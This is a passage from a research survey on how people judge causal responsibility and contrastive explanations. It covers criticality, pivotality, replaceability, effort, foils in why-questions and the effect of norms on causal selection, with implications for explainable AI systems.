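Lagnado and colleagues explain the difference by criticality, which is how important an agent's contribution was expected to be before anyone acted. Their rule for calculating it is simple. A player whose success is essential to the team has criticality 1, and players who can stand in for one another divide it equally, so two such players get 1/2 each. With only two players, the scores are:

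| Rule for winning | Pivotality if both succeed | Pivotality if both fail | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

When both players succeed, each is more responsible on both pivotality and criticality if the team needed both successes than if it needed only one. When both fail, pivotality is higher if one success would have been enough, while criticality is still higher if the team needed both.

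To find out which one people follow, Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people to judge contestants in a game show who had to click on a moving dot often enough in a limited time. Participants rated how critical a player was in various teams, then how responsible the player was for particular wins and losses. When everyone on a team failed, participants held the player more responsible under the stricter rule, although pivotality predicts the opposite. They did so even in teams of four, where the player's pivotality was 1/4 under the stricter rule and 1 under the looser one.

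Pivotality still mattered. Among players whose success was essential, mean responsibility was 48 out of 100 when two other results would have had to change to make the player pivotal, 58 when one would, and over 80 when none would. The model therefore takes a weighted average of the two:

responsibility = *a* + *W* × criticality + (1 − *W*) × pivotality,

where *a* is a constant and *W* is a weight between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the two kinds of failure in the table would tie at 0.75, so people must have given criticality more than half the weight in those cases. The combined model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone. Replacing the graded pivotality score with a plain but-for test lowered the correlation only to 0.89. The case for the grading therefore depends on particular patterns such as the rise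 from 48 to 58, which a yes-or-no test cannot produce.

### What the action shows about the person

Two people can make the same difference to an outcome and still get different amounts of credit. In *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018), 83 people judged either goalkeepers facing penalties or game-show contestants guessing where a two-coloured spinner would stop. Each player chose an option with a known chance of success, from 20% to 80%. In both tasks, people blamed players more for failing with an unlikely option than with a likely one. But goalkeepers got more credit for saving a shot on the unlikely side than on the likely side, while contestants got less credit for winning on the unlikely colour than on the likely one.

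The explanation offered by Gerstenberg and colleagues is that people use an action to work out what sort of person they are dealing with. Saving an unlikely shot suggests skill. Nobody has much skill at predicting a spinner, so betting on the unlikely colour suggests poor judgment, even when it pays off. In their model,

responsibility = *a* + *w*₁ × (change in expected future performance) + *w*₂ × pivotality.

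To calculate the change, the model assumes three types of player. Skilled players tend to pick whatever will work this time (expected performance 1), average players tend to follow the odds (0.63), and unskilled players tend to pick whatever won't work this time (0).

A success on the unlikely side can raise a player's expected performance more or less than a success on the likely side, depending on the assumed mix of skill among players. Suppose goalkeepers are equally likely to be skilled, average or unskilled, so that an unknown goalkeeper's expected performance is 0.54. With the setting that best fitted the experiments, a skilled goalkeeper goes the right way 82% of the time and an unskilled one 18%. An average goalkeeper goes the right way only 29% of the time when the ball goes to the 20% side. By Bayes' rule, a save on that side raises the probability that the goalkeeper is skilled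 from 33% to 63%, and expected performance to 0.78. A save on the 80% side raises expected performance to 0.74. Now suppose that no spinner contestants are skilled and 70% are average. Expected performance starts at 0.44 and rises to 0.50 after a win on the unlikely colour, but to 0.57 after a win on the likely colour.

In a second experiment, the researchers explicitly told 82 new participants that some contestants could foresee where the spinner would land. The preference for safe bets disappeared on average, because about half the participants now gave more credit for the long shot. A third experiment asked 41 people about gardeners choosing between fertilisers, and varied whether the other fertiliser would also have worked. People gave more credit and blame when the choice had made a difference to the outcome. Across these two experiments, the full model's predictions correlated with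 the ratings at 0.86, compared with 0.70 without pivotality and 0.63 with pivotality alone.

Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to committees again in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*. They described members of two political parties voting on a policy that one of the parties supported. A vote against the party line is surprising, and more so if nobody else casts one. One group of 40 people rated how surprising and how important particular votes were, and another 208 people rated how responsible the voters were. Across 24 votes that both groups saw, surprise and importance together predicted responsibility with a correlation of 0.86. The voter rated most responsible cast the only vote for a policy that needed one vote to pass, on a committee made up entirely of the party that opposed it.

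Over the full set of 170 votes, however, surprise contributed little. A model with only the causal factors (pivotality and the number of people who voted the same way as the result) reached 0.76, and adding surprise raised this to 0.77. The fuller model also did better in a statistical check on held-out data, so the effect is probably real, but predictions of these judgments are almost as accurate without considering the voter's character.

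The effect of the number of voters seems to conflict with the criticality model. When a policy needs all five votes and gets them, every supporter is pivotal. The same is true when it needs only one vote and gets exactly one. Criticality is 1 where all five votes are essential and 1/5 where any one would do, so the model should predict higher ratings for the voters in the first case. Participants instead rated the lone vote about 22 points more important. The comparison isn't clean, because the lone voter had also crossed party lines and the question was about importance, not responsibility. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a rule fitted to game-show teams will carry over to committees.

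### Who else would have done it, and how hard they tried

In Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, a village builds ships, and each ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. All three contribute equally and the ship always gets built. What varies is how many other villagers could have taken each person's place. If each possible replacement *i* would have agreed to help with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of finding someone is

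replaceability = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The more replaceable a person is, the less responsible they should seem for the work they did. Replaceability is the chance that at least one replacement is free. With three possible replacements, it is 0.98 if each has a 75% chance of being free and 0.58 if each has a 25% chance.

Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments with 100 people each. Half the participants judged villagers and the other half judged gears in a machine, with spare gears as the replacements. In the first experiment, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for villagers and 0.96 for gears. These correlations are impressive, but the effect was rather small. In the second experiment, villagers with four replacements got a mean rating of 63 when the replacements were mostly free and 70 when they were mostly busy. A large minority of participants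 ignored replacements altogether. Of the 50 people who judged villagers in the first experiment, 18 gave ratings that fitted best with the view that equal contributions deserve equal responsibility.

The experiments covered only successes, but the model implies that people should also blame someone less for a harm that another person would have done anyway. Some earlier work supports this. According to *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), theories of responsibility imply that people will hold the person who makes a harmful decision responsible, but it is less clear how people will judge the person who carries it out. People hold the decider more responsible. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest this may be because the decider could easily have found someone else to carry out the decision.

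None of these scores accounts for effort. Suppose two people fail to lift a crate that takes 120 kilograms of force. Each exerts 50, but one could have exerted 100, while 50 was the other's maximum. The stronger person made half the effort of the other and was the only one who could have changed the result by trying harder. Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2023), in *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks*, compared explanations based on such factors in four experiments with 717 people. The model that best described the judgments combined each person's actual effort with whether a different effort could have changed the outcome. It also did best on separate data from 99 people. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) report in *Actual or counterfactual?* that language models instead rely mainly on force in such a task.

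### One boat, several verdicts

The models can diverge widely on a single case. Ana, a carpenter, and Ben, a tailor, built a sailing boat, which required one person from each trade. Ana usually refused to help with such projects, and Ben always agreed. Three other carpenters lived nearby, each with a 50% chance of agreeing to help, but there was no other tailor. Ana worked at half her capacity and Ben at full capacity, and the boat would not have been finished if either had done less.

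| What the model considers | Ana | Ben | More responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotality | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Criticality | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| What the action reveals | More generous than expected | As expected | Ana |
| Replaceability | 0.875 | 0 | Ben |
| Actual effort | Half | Full | Ben |
| Possible effort | Less would have meant failure | Less would have meant failure | Neither |

Even the ties depend on how someone describes the case. If the model includes the three other carpenters and assumes they would all have agreed, the boat depends on Ana only after three changes, so her pivotality falls from 1 to 1/4.

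No experiment has put all these factors into one task, so nobody knows how people would trade them off here. Each research team varied the factors it cared about and held the rest constant, and the high correlations come from within those tasks. In most of the tasks, people also act independently and without a boss. Lagnado and colleagues note that psychologists have paid little attention to chains of command, although the inquest into the siege cleared the individual marksmen and criticised the police's handling of the event. Researchers have since adapted this kind of model to a person and an AI sharing the driving of a car. A developer who wants a system to assign responsibility "as people do" would first have to decide which of these functions to copy, and for what kind of case.

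### Responsibility, blame and wrongdoing

The marksmen were causally responsible for the barrister's death, but the inquest found that they had fired lawfully, in defence of themselves or others. Blame depends on what someone knew, intended and had reason to do, as well as on what they caused.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility to account for what an agent knew. An agent's blame is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. If a committee member votes for a harmful policy and beforehand thinks a 6–5 win and an 11–0 win equally likely, the two degrees of responsibility are 1 and 1/6, so the member's blame is 7/12, whichever result follows. A doctor whose patient dies of an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen is a cause of the death but gets almost no blame.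 The definition ignores intentions, so a voter who wants the harm and one who merely accepts it get the same blame if they expected the same results.

Langenhoff and colleagues tested whether people judge responsibility differently when the matter is a moral one. They analysed the answers of 236 people who read about five committee votes. Some read about a policy to set government documents in Arial, and the others read about one to bring back corporal punishment in schools. In the Arial votes, a fully pivotal voter, whose vote decided the outcome, got about 38 points more responsibility than the model would give a voter with no pivotality. In the corporal punishment votes, the difference was about 9 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. A third group rated how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment, and their ratings were about the same whether or not the vote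 was pivotal.

Langenhoff and colleagues found little support when they retested this apparent shift from judging what difference an action made to judging what kind of person would do it as the stakes become moral. They showed 50 people 24 votes on policies ranging from harmless to very bad, and asked each person about importance, surprise, responsibility and wrongfulness. Importance predicted responsibility just as strongly for the bad policies as for the neutral ones. The researchers conclude that the weight of surprise did not shift as predicted either, though their estimates suggest it mattered slightly more when the policy was bad.

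The contrast between responsibility and wrongfulness was much clearer. On a standardised scale, importance had a weight of 0.72 for responsibility and about zero for wrongfulness, while surprise had a weight of 0.09 for responsibility and 0.43 for wrongfulness. Across the 24 votes, average ratings of responsibility and wrongfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

The wording of the question may explain why the two experiments disagreed. The earlier question was how responsible a voter was for corporal punishment "being introduced in schools", which people could easily take to be about moral responsibility. The later question was how responsible the voter was for "the policy passing", which sounds more like a question about vote counting. If that is the reason, the same people apply different standards depending on how the outcome is described. The studies behind the models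 also used different wording. Gerstenberg and colleagues asked about blame and credit, whereas Lagnado and colleagues asked how responsible a player was. Part of the models' disagreement may therefore come from the questions, and a developer who pooled the ratings as examples of "human responsibility judgment" would be averaging answers to different questions.

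## Why do people ask "why this rather than that?", and can a system supply the right contrast?

The right answer to a "why" question depends on its foil (the alternative the asker has in mind), whether the question is about a forest fire or a person's behaviour. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton supposedly said he did it because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

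People usually ask why when something has surprised them. The foil is what they expected instead, so it gives the explainer a clue to what they don't know. In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule for using that clue, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, the explainer cites a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history that led to Q not happening. In the case of the two forests, the dry wood meets this condition but the lightning doesn't, because it struck both.

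David Lewis had suggested a slightly different rule, under which the explainer cites something in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. His rule requires the explainer to imagine how Q would have come about, while Lipton's requires comparing actual histories.

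Another philosopher, Dennis Temple, doubted that such questions needed a separate theory, since "why P rather than Q?" could just mean "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the second question requires a fuller answer. Miller illustrates the point with a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings cannot fully explain why the program labelled it a bee, because the program also checked its legs, eyes and stinger. But they can explain why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, since flies have two wings.

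### One refusal, several right answers

Suppose a lender takes an applicant's income in thousands and subtracts 10 for each payment missed in the past year. It approves the loan if the result is at least the amount requested, also in thousands. Nadia earns 30,000, has missed one payment and asks for 25,000. Her score is 30 − 10 = 20, so the lender refuses. She wants to know why, but she could be comparing her refusal with any of these approvals:

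| Approved application | Score | Score needed | Why Nadia's application failed and this one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own last year, with the same income and request but no missed payments | 30 | 25 | She missed a payment |
| A colleague's, with one missed payment and the same request but an income of 40,000 | 30 | 25 | Her income is lower |
| A friend's, with the same income and one missed payment but a request for 20,000 | 20 | 20 | She asked for more |

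The formula and Nadia's application are the same in every row. All three answers are faithful to the lender's calculation, but each is right for only one of the comparisons. If Nadia is comparing with last year, hearing that her income was too low will confuse her, because it hasn't changed.

### Miller's definition

Miller turns Lipton's rule into a definition that a program can apply to a structural causal model. When the questioner is comparing two real cases, as Nadia is, a contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables, *X* = *x* and *X* = *y*, that meets four conditions:

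- *X* = *x* is at least part of a cause of the outcome in the first case.
- *X* = *y* is at least part of a cause of the outcome in the second case.
- *x* and *y* differ on every variable in *X*.
- No further variable could join *X* without breaking one of the other conditions.

In Nadia's comparison with last year, the difference is one missed payment rather than none. Her income doesn't explain the difference because it was 30,000 both times.

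The foil can also be an outcome that never happened, as in "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?". The second condition then becomes that *X* = *y* must be part of a cause of the foil in some altered version of the case that the model allows. Nadia's question now has three kinds of answer. She could have earned 35,000 rather than 30,000, missed no payments rather than one, or asked for 20,000 rather than 25,000. When a system has only two possible outputs, naming the other one as the foil hardly narrows the answer. If the model could never produce the foil, no pair meets the conditions, and Miller thinks the system should explain that the foil was impossible.

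A contrastive cause counts as an explanation only if it also tells the listener something new. Miller represents the listener's knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible. The fact must hold and the foil must fail in all of them, but *X* = *x* must hold in some and not in others. This basic version assumes the listener knows how the system works and is unsure about the facts of the case. Loan applicants are usually in the opposite position, since they know what they earn but not how the lender calculates the score.

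The definition also has a technical flaw. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, point out that Miller based it on an early account of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, which Halpern has since revised. Under the early account, an explanation can include irrelevant facts. In one example, lightning alone is enough to start a fire, and the listener already knows that it struck. "Lightning and no match" then counts as an explanation, although the match makes no difference. McAreavey and Liu keep the contrastive part of the definition and offer two repaired versions, each based on a later account.

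### The smallest change that flips the output

Many explanation tools look for a case that is as similar as possible to the actual one but gets a different output, without starting from anyone's question. The result is usually called a *counterfactual explanation*. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) describes an app that tells a partygoer they could be under the drink-driving limit if they stopped drinking for 30 minutes.

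The smallest change depends on how the tool measures distance. Nadia would have got her loan if she had earned 5,000 more or asked for 5,000 less. That is a 17% rise in income or a 20% cut in the loan, so a tool that measured proportions would show her that an income of 35,000 would have been enough. This is true and may be useful advice, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused her this year and not last year.

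Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input, while a contrastive one describes the difference between two outcomes. They note that the two explanations are hard to tell apart when there are only two outcomes but can differ widely when there are several. If a system recommends one of a dozen treatments, the smallest input change that alters the recommendation may lead to a treatment the doctor never considered.

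### When nobody states the foil

People often leave the foil out of their question. The simplest remedy is to ask for it, as *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) recommends. But this takes effort, and to learn what the user would have decided, a system has to hold back its advice until they have decided. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend to dislike getting an AI's help after they have made a decision.

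A system can instead predict the foil. Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on the choices of people who had no AI help, and used its most likely wrong answer as the foil. Such a prediction may describe people in general rather than the person asking. Choices in the training data varied a lot between people, so a single foil was bound to miss what many of them had in mind.

When a question names no foil, Winikoff's programs combine the answers for every alternative that was open at that point. The programs act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, and one of them fetches coffee. Asked why it took its own staff card instead of someone else's, it gives two factors: it had a card, and it preferred to use its own. Asked only why it picked up its own card, it gives six, including its wish for kitchen coffee and the absence of a colleague who has a coffee machine, because going to the coffee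 shop was one of the open alternatives. Covering every plausible foil avoids a wrong guess, but it can lose the brevity that made contrastive explanation attractive.

The remaining option is to default to the normal case, much as the credit rules do when they compare an applicant with the average one. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a default in a collision-avoidance system for ships. When the system proposes a turn, it compares the turn with staying on the planned route, which is a sensible guess about what an officer expects. But an officer who already agrees that the ship must maneuver wants to know why it should turn to starboard rather than slow down. The researchers therefore also picked a second foil by hand for each situation. A default can also come from outside the system. In medicine, it could be the treatment that official guidelines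 recommend, though that would not help a doctor who had already ruled it out.

### Do contrasts help people predict, decide or learn?

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so it matters what an experiment measured. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) mentions a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any test with users.

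Their own experiment measured how well 127 people could predict a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit. A second group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

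Over both stages, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically reliable. The counterfactual group was clearly more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group (27.8 against 22.8 on a questionnaire) and trusted the app more, although it had not predicted the app reliably better. It did not reliably exceed the control group, which had received no explanation, on either satisfaction or trust.

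The doctoral thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) reports two follow-up experiments, with 136 and 211 people. It concludes from all three experiments that counterfactual explanations improve understanding, that they are slightly better than causal ones, and that people prefer them. But Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated insulin app in which contrastive rules made people feel they understood the app better without helping them predict what it would do, compared with people who had no explanations. The people given these rules also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

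Buçinca and colleagues tested whether contrasts improve people's own skill. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A one-sided explanation gave every reason for the AI's choice, pilates. Participants given the contrastive version read that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates was better for flexibility. Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with their assigned form of help, and five more alone. The researchers made the AI wrong in about two tasks out of seven.

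| Help during the 14 tasks | Right answers with help | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right answers afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The predicted contrast taught people reliably more than the one-sided explanation. The contrast with their own choice did not, even though it was certain to have the right foil, possibly because participants who already agreed with the AI had nothing to contrast and got a one-sided explanation instead. The group assigned contrasts with their own choices also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw a predicted contrast before deciding. A fifth group saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise and got 41% right afterwards. The difference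 from 47% was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that a well-chosen foil matters. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable foil. They tested skill only within the same session, so it is unknown whether the gain lasts.

While the AI was helping, no type of explanation led to more accurate decisions than the others, and contrasts did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the foil was even worse, so the explanation correctly argued for the better of two wrong answers. A contrast can help people catch an error only if one of the two options is right. Participants also could not tell how much they were learning, since how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they improved.

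*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found better performance with counterfactual explanations in a task based on predictions about business processes. The explanations helped most when the researchers had labelled the AI as inaccurate. People who believed it was accurate may have trusted its predictions without relying much on the explanations.

Winikoff measured only opinions, analysing 104 people's answers about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. People who got contrastive explanations trusted the machines more than people who got full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. But they did not trust them reliably more than people who got no explanation, and they rated the explanations no higher for quality or level of detail. In direct comparisons, people preferred the contrastive explanation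 in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. A badly chosen foil may be why people preferred the full explanation in one situation. The robot explained why it had turned a pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, so it never told people who wondered "why now?" that the pancake was ready to turn.

Trust is a poor measure of whether someone can supervise a machine. Winikoff cites an earlier driving study that came closer to testing that ability. It found that contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding of an autonomous vehicle, but made them better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

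Jose and colleagues tested their ship system with only four people, but all were experienced officers who could plausibly have the job of overseeing one. The officers accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. They found the contrasts helpful for understanding the system's aims, especially when several ships were nearby, but the explanations could also add to their workload. Each explanation gives the single objective on which the proposed manoeuvre most improves on the alternative, such as the distance at which it passes another ship. It leaves out anything the alternative does better, which an officer would need to know before overruling the system.

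## Is the pull of norms on causal judgment an error or a sensible habit?

A developer who copies human causal selection also copies its sensitivity to rules. When Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, but only the professor breaks a rule by doing so, people name the professor as the cause of the missing pens. A system built to match people will repeat this pattern even if it is a mistake, but if the pattern serves a purpose, a system that ignores rules may explain events less well than a person would.

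### The case for calling it an error

John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes him as writing that people have "philosophically speaking, no right to give the name of cause to one of them". Lewis's remark about invidious discrimination belongs to the same tradition. The fire depended on both the lightning and the dry wood, so on their view anyone who singles out one as the cause, even with the facts right, is adding something that isn't part of the causation.

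The psychologist Mark Alicke makes the more serious charge that people exaggerate someone's part in an outcome to justify blaming them. According to his culpable control account, the urge to blame comes from disapproving of what the person did. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes his 1992 experiment about a speeding driver who hits another car. In one version the driver was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine from them. People saw the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause, although his reason for hurrying had no bearing on the collision.

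The philosopher Justin Sytsma later repeated the study and found that people also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, which would be relevant to whether that driver caused the harm. Sytsma thinks the ordinary word "cause" partly means "responsible". If so, people who apply it more readily to rule-breakers are using the word correctly, as long as the broken rule is connected to the harm.

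Samland and Waldmann attribute the effect of norms to an ambiguous test question. "Did Mark cause the accident?" can mean either "Did Mark's action produce it?" or "Is Mark accountable for it?", and people who read a story about a broken rule tend to answer the second question. In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* (2015), people learned what caused what by watching a series of trials, and norms then no longer influenced their causal judgments. On this account, the effect is not a reasoning error, but a developer who used the usual ratings to score causal explanations would be comparing them with judgments of accountability.

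### Cases with nobody to blame

Blame and accountability cannot fully explain the effect of norms on causal judgment, because norms also affect judgments about objects, which nobody can hold to account. Hitchcock and Knobe gave two stories to 3,422 people, including 327 who taught philosophy or had a doctorate in it. In one, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. On a seven-point scale, people rated the red wire 4.9 as the cause and the black wire 2.7. Henne and colleagues found the same kind of preference with balls and a paddle, before anything had gone wrong.

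The other story involves people but ends well. A doctor approves a drug for a patient with kidney problems, against hospital policy, a pharmacist confirms that it is in stock, and the patient recovers. People rated the doctor's decision at 3.9 and the pharmacist's at 2.5. The doctor's score is just below the middle of the scale, so people did not quite agree that the decision caused the recovery, but a wish to blame the doctor should not have raised the score at all. The philosophers gave higher ratings than everyone else but showed the same preferences, with ratings of 5.3 and 3.5 in both stories.

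### Choosing where to intervene

Hitchcock and Knobe explain these results by arguing that people use "the cause" to pick out what should be changed. Someone who knows the whole causal structure of an event can work out what would happen under any change to it, but still needs to single out the changes worth making. For example, a student who fails a test would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the drinking is worth her attention.

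Hitchcock and Knobe's reasons for changing the abnormal factor vary with the kind of norm. In one example, a journal reviewer rejects a paper because it uses "and" more than three times a page. The author could avoid such unusual reviewers or avoid the word, but avoiding the word would be wasted effort with almost every other reviewer. When the norm is moral, as with the pens, stopping the professor ends a wrong, while stopping the assistant inconveniences someone who was entitled to a pen. In the machine, moving the black wire would also have prevented the short circuit, but the designers assumed the wire would be there, and moving it might break something else. Hitchcock and Knobe do not claim that people consciously reason this way or that the habit evolved for this purpose, and they accept that it will sometimes pick out a poor factor to change.

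The two-box game from the earlier worked example gives a way to check the statistical part of the argument. The likely draw succeeds 80% of the time and the unlikely one 20%. Someone who could fix the result of one draw would change the chance of winning as follows:

| Rule for winning | Nothing fixed | Likely draw always succeeds | Unlikely draw always succeeds | Likely draw always fails | Unlikely draw always fails |
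|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 16% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Either enough | 84% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 80% |

When a win requires both draws to succeed, a person who wants more wins should guarantee the unlikely one. When either is enough, a person who wants fewer wins should prevent the likely one. People select these same draws as causes. For the opposite goals, both draws are equally good targets, so the selected cause is never a worse target than the other. Woodward, who favours this rationale, makes the same argument with fires and diseases.

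The case for favoring rare causes is weaker than it looks for anyone investigating a failure. Investigators usually want to prevent the next failure, and if a fire needs both lightning and dry wood, removing either will prevent it, so the lightning's rarity alone is no reason to name it as the cause. Woodward also points out that rare causes are not always easy to change, and lightning is an example.

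Woodward interprets Morris and colleagues as saying that causal selection tells people how effective future interventions would be. *Looking back to plan ahead* gives a formal account of how this could work. For example, people judge in each case whether good sales came from a viral advertising campaign or a celebrity endorsement, and over many cases these judgments guide them toward what works. This helps with planning because people tend to select rare events that need only common conditions to have their effect, and actions that need only common conditions will usually work again. The account explains why a planner would want such judgments, but showing that people who rely on them act more effectively takes a different kind of experiment, one that measures the results of their actions.

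### Rules with no bearing on the harm

If people selected causes only to find good interventions, breaking an irrelevant rule would not affect their causal judgments. Güver and Kneer tested this in five experiments with 2,688 people. In one story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows the powder can burn. His cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. In another, sparks from a builder's saw ignite rubbish bags Mark has left outside his block of flats.

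Some participants read a version in which Mark broke no rule. Others read one in which he broke a relevant rule, a sensible but irrelevant one, or a pointless one. A separate group saw the version without a rule alongside one of the others. The table gives the effect of rule-breaking on causal ratings in standard deviations.

| Rule that Mark broke | Effect when people read one version | Effect when people compared two | People who rated both versions the same |
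|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 | About a third |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 | Over 70% |
| Everyone to wear a green cap | 0.45 | About 0 | Over 80% |
| No objects near the entrance | 1.85 | 0.79 | 42% |
| Blue rubbish bags only | 1.08 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Bags to be tied with a sailor's knot | 0.89 | 0.13 | 78% |

People who read only one version saw Mark as more of a cause of the burns if he had left off his green cap. The two columns of effects are not measured in quite the same way, because the effect in a comparison depends on how much each person's two ratings varied, so the last column is clearer evidence. Most people who could see that the cap was the only difference gave it no weight, so the effect of the cap is a mistake by people's own standards.

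The smoking ban still made a difference to about two-thirds of the people who compared versions, so they weren't simply guessing what the experimenters were after and repeating their first answer to look consistent. People also didn't infer that a man without a cap must be careless. Before learning of any injuries, some participants in two of the experiments judged whether Mark could have foreseen them. Irrelevant rules did not affect those judgments but still raised the same people's causal ratings afterwards.

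Güver and Kneer conclude that a wish to blame distorts people's causal ratings. In the experiments where they checked, blame statistically accounted for almost all of the effect, but people rated blame and causation in one sitting, so this can't show which judgment came first. Güver and Kneer are more cautious about relevant rules, whose effect shrank in the comparisons but survived. More than one process must be at work, since the wish to blame cannot explain the red wire and the search for good interventions cannot explain the green cap. A system trained on the ratings would learn all these processes together.

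### Things that nobody did

Omissions make it difficult for a developer to remove norms from causal selection altogether. Bebb and Beebee (2024), in *Causal Selection and Egalitarianism*, consider Jack, a gardener who fails to water the plants in his care. The plants would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered them. People say that Jack's failure killed the plants and that the Queen's did not, because watering them was Jack's job. Without some norm, an explanation would have to include everyone who did not water the plants, or leave out Jack.

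The norm need not be moral. *Absence and Abnormality* gives the example of an alarm clock that does not go off and makes its owner late for a meeting. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment about a factory where Lauren is supposed to oil the machines and Jane is not. Nobody oils them, and one breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave 3.34 to the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the same claim about Jane. A system that explains a breakdown by a missed inspection likewise needs information about whose job the inspection was.

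Bebb and Beebee worry that if people are right about both Jack and the Queen, causation seems to depend on human expectations and not just on the world. But they think it would be too hasty to treat the selection experiments as settling the matter.

### What Woodward would keep and what he would change

Woodward thinks the worry comes from assuming there is only one causal question. People ask several, and once someone has specified the question, an answer can be objectively right or wrong. Norms should affect the answers to some of these questions but not others.

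Norms do not belong in a judgment of how powerful a cause is. If a poison kills nine in ten of the people who swallow it, that rate does not depend on how many people swallow it, and neither does the fact that it killed a particular victim. Woodward values such judgments because people can apply them in places where the cause is more or less common. Norms also should not affect judgments in cases like Suzy and Billy's, where Suzy's rock broke the bottle whether or not she had permission to throw it.

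Woodward thinks that norms can sensibly guide causal judgment when the question is which factor to act on. If faculty keep taking pens, the best intervention is to enforce the rule that they shouldn't, and the same reasoning picks out Jack over the Queen. He also explores a rationale that he credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng. A doctor who sees symptoms that either of two diseases could produce, and has no other evidence, should attribute them to the more common disease. If people treat disjunctive cases, where either cause is enough, as this kind of problem, they will favour the normal cause, as they do. For a conjunctive fire, which needs both a match and dry leaves, they would have to ask instead why there is usually no fire. A missing match is a more common reason than a lack of dry leaves, so they would pick the match. But people in the experiments already know that both causes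 occurred, so they have nothing to infer, which Woodward admits is somewhat puzzling.

These rationales also cover some of the harder results. Woodward suggests that people in the three-urn game first pick out the most likely winning pair of draws, those from the middle urn and the 95% urn, and then name the less likely of the two as the cause. This predicts that people will choose the middle urn, without requiring a stability parameter. It also fits the later finding by Konuk and colleagues that people rate this pair above the others.

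Woodward does not defend every causal judgment that people make. He imagines a patient with an immune system weakened by, for example, malnutrition, who dies of an infection. Coroners will very likely name the infection as the cause of death. Some public health researchers would name the malnutrition, and he thinks they have the better case, because almost any infection would have killed the patient.

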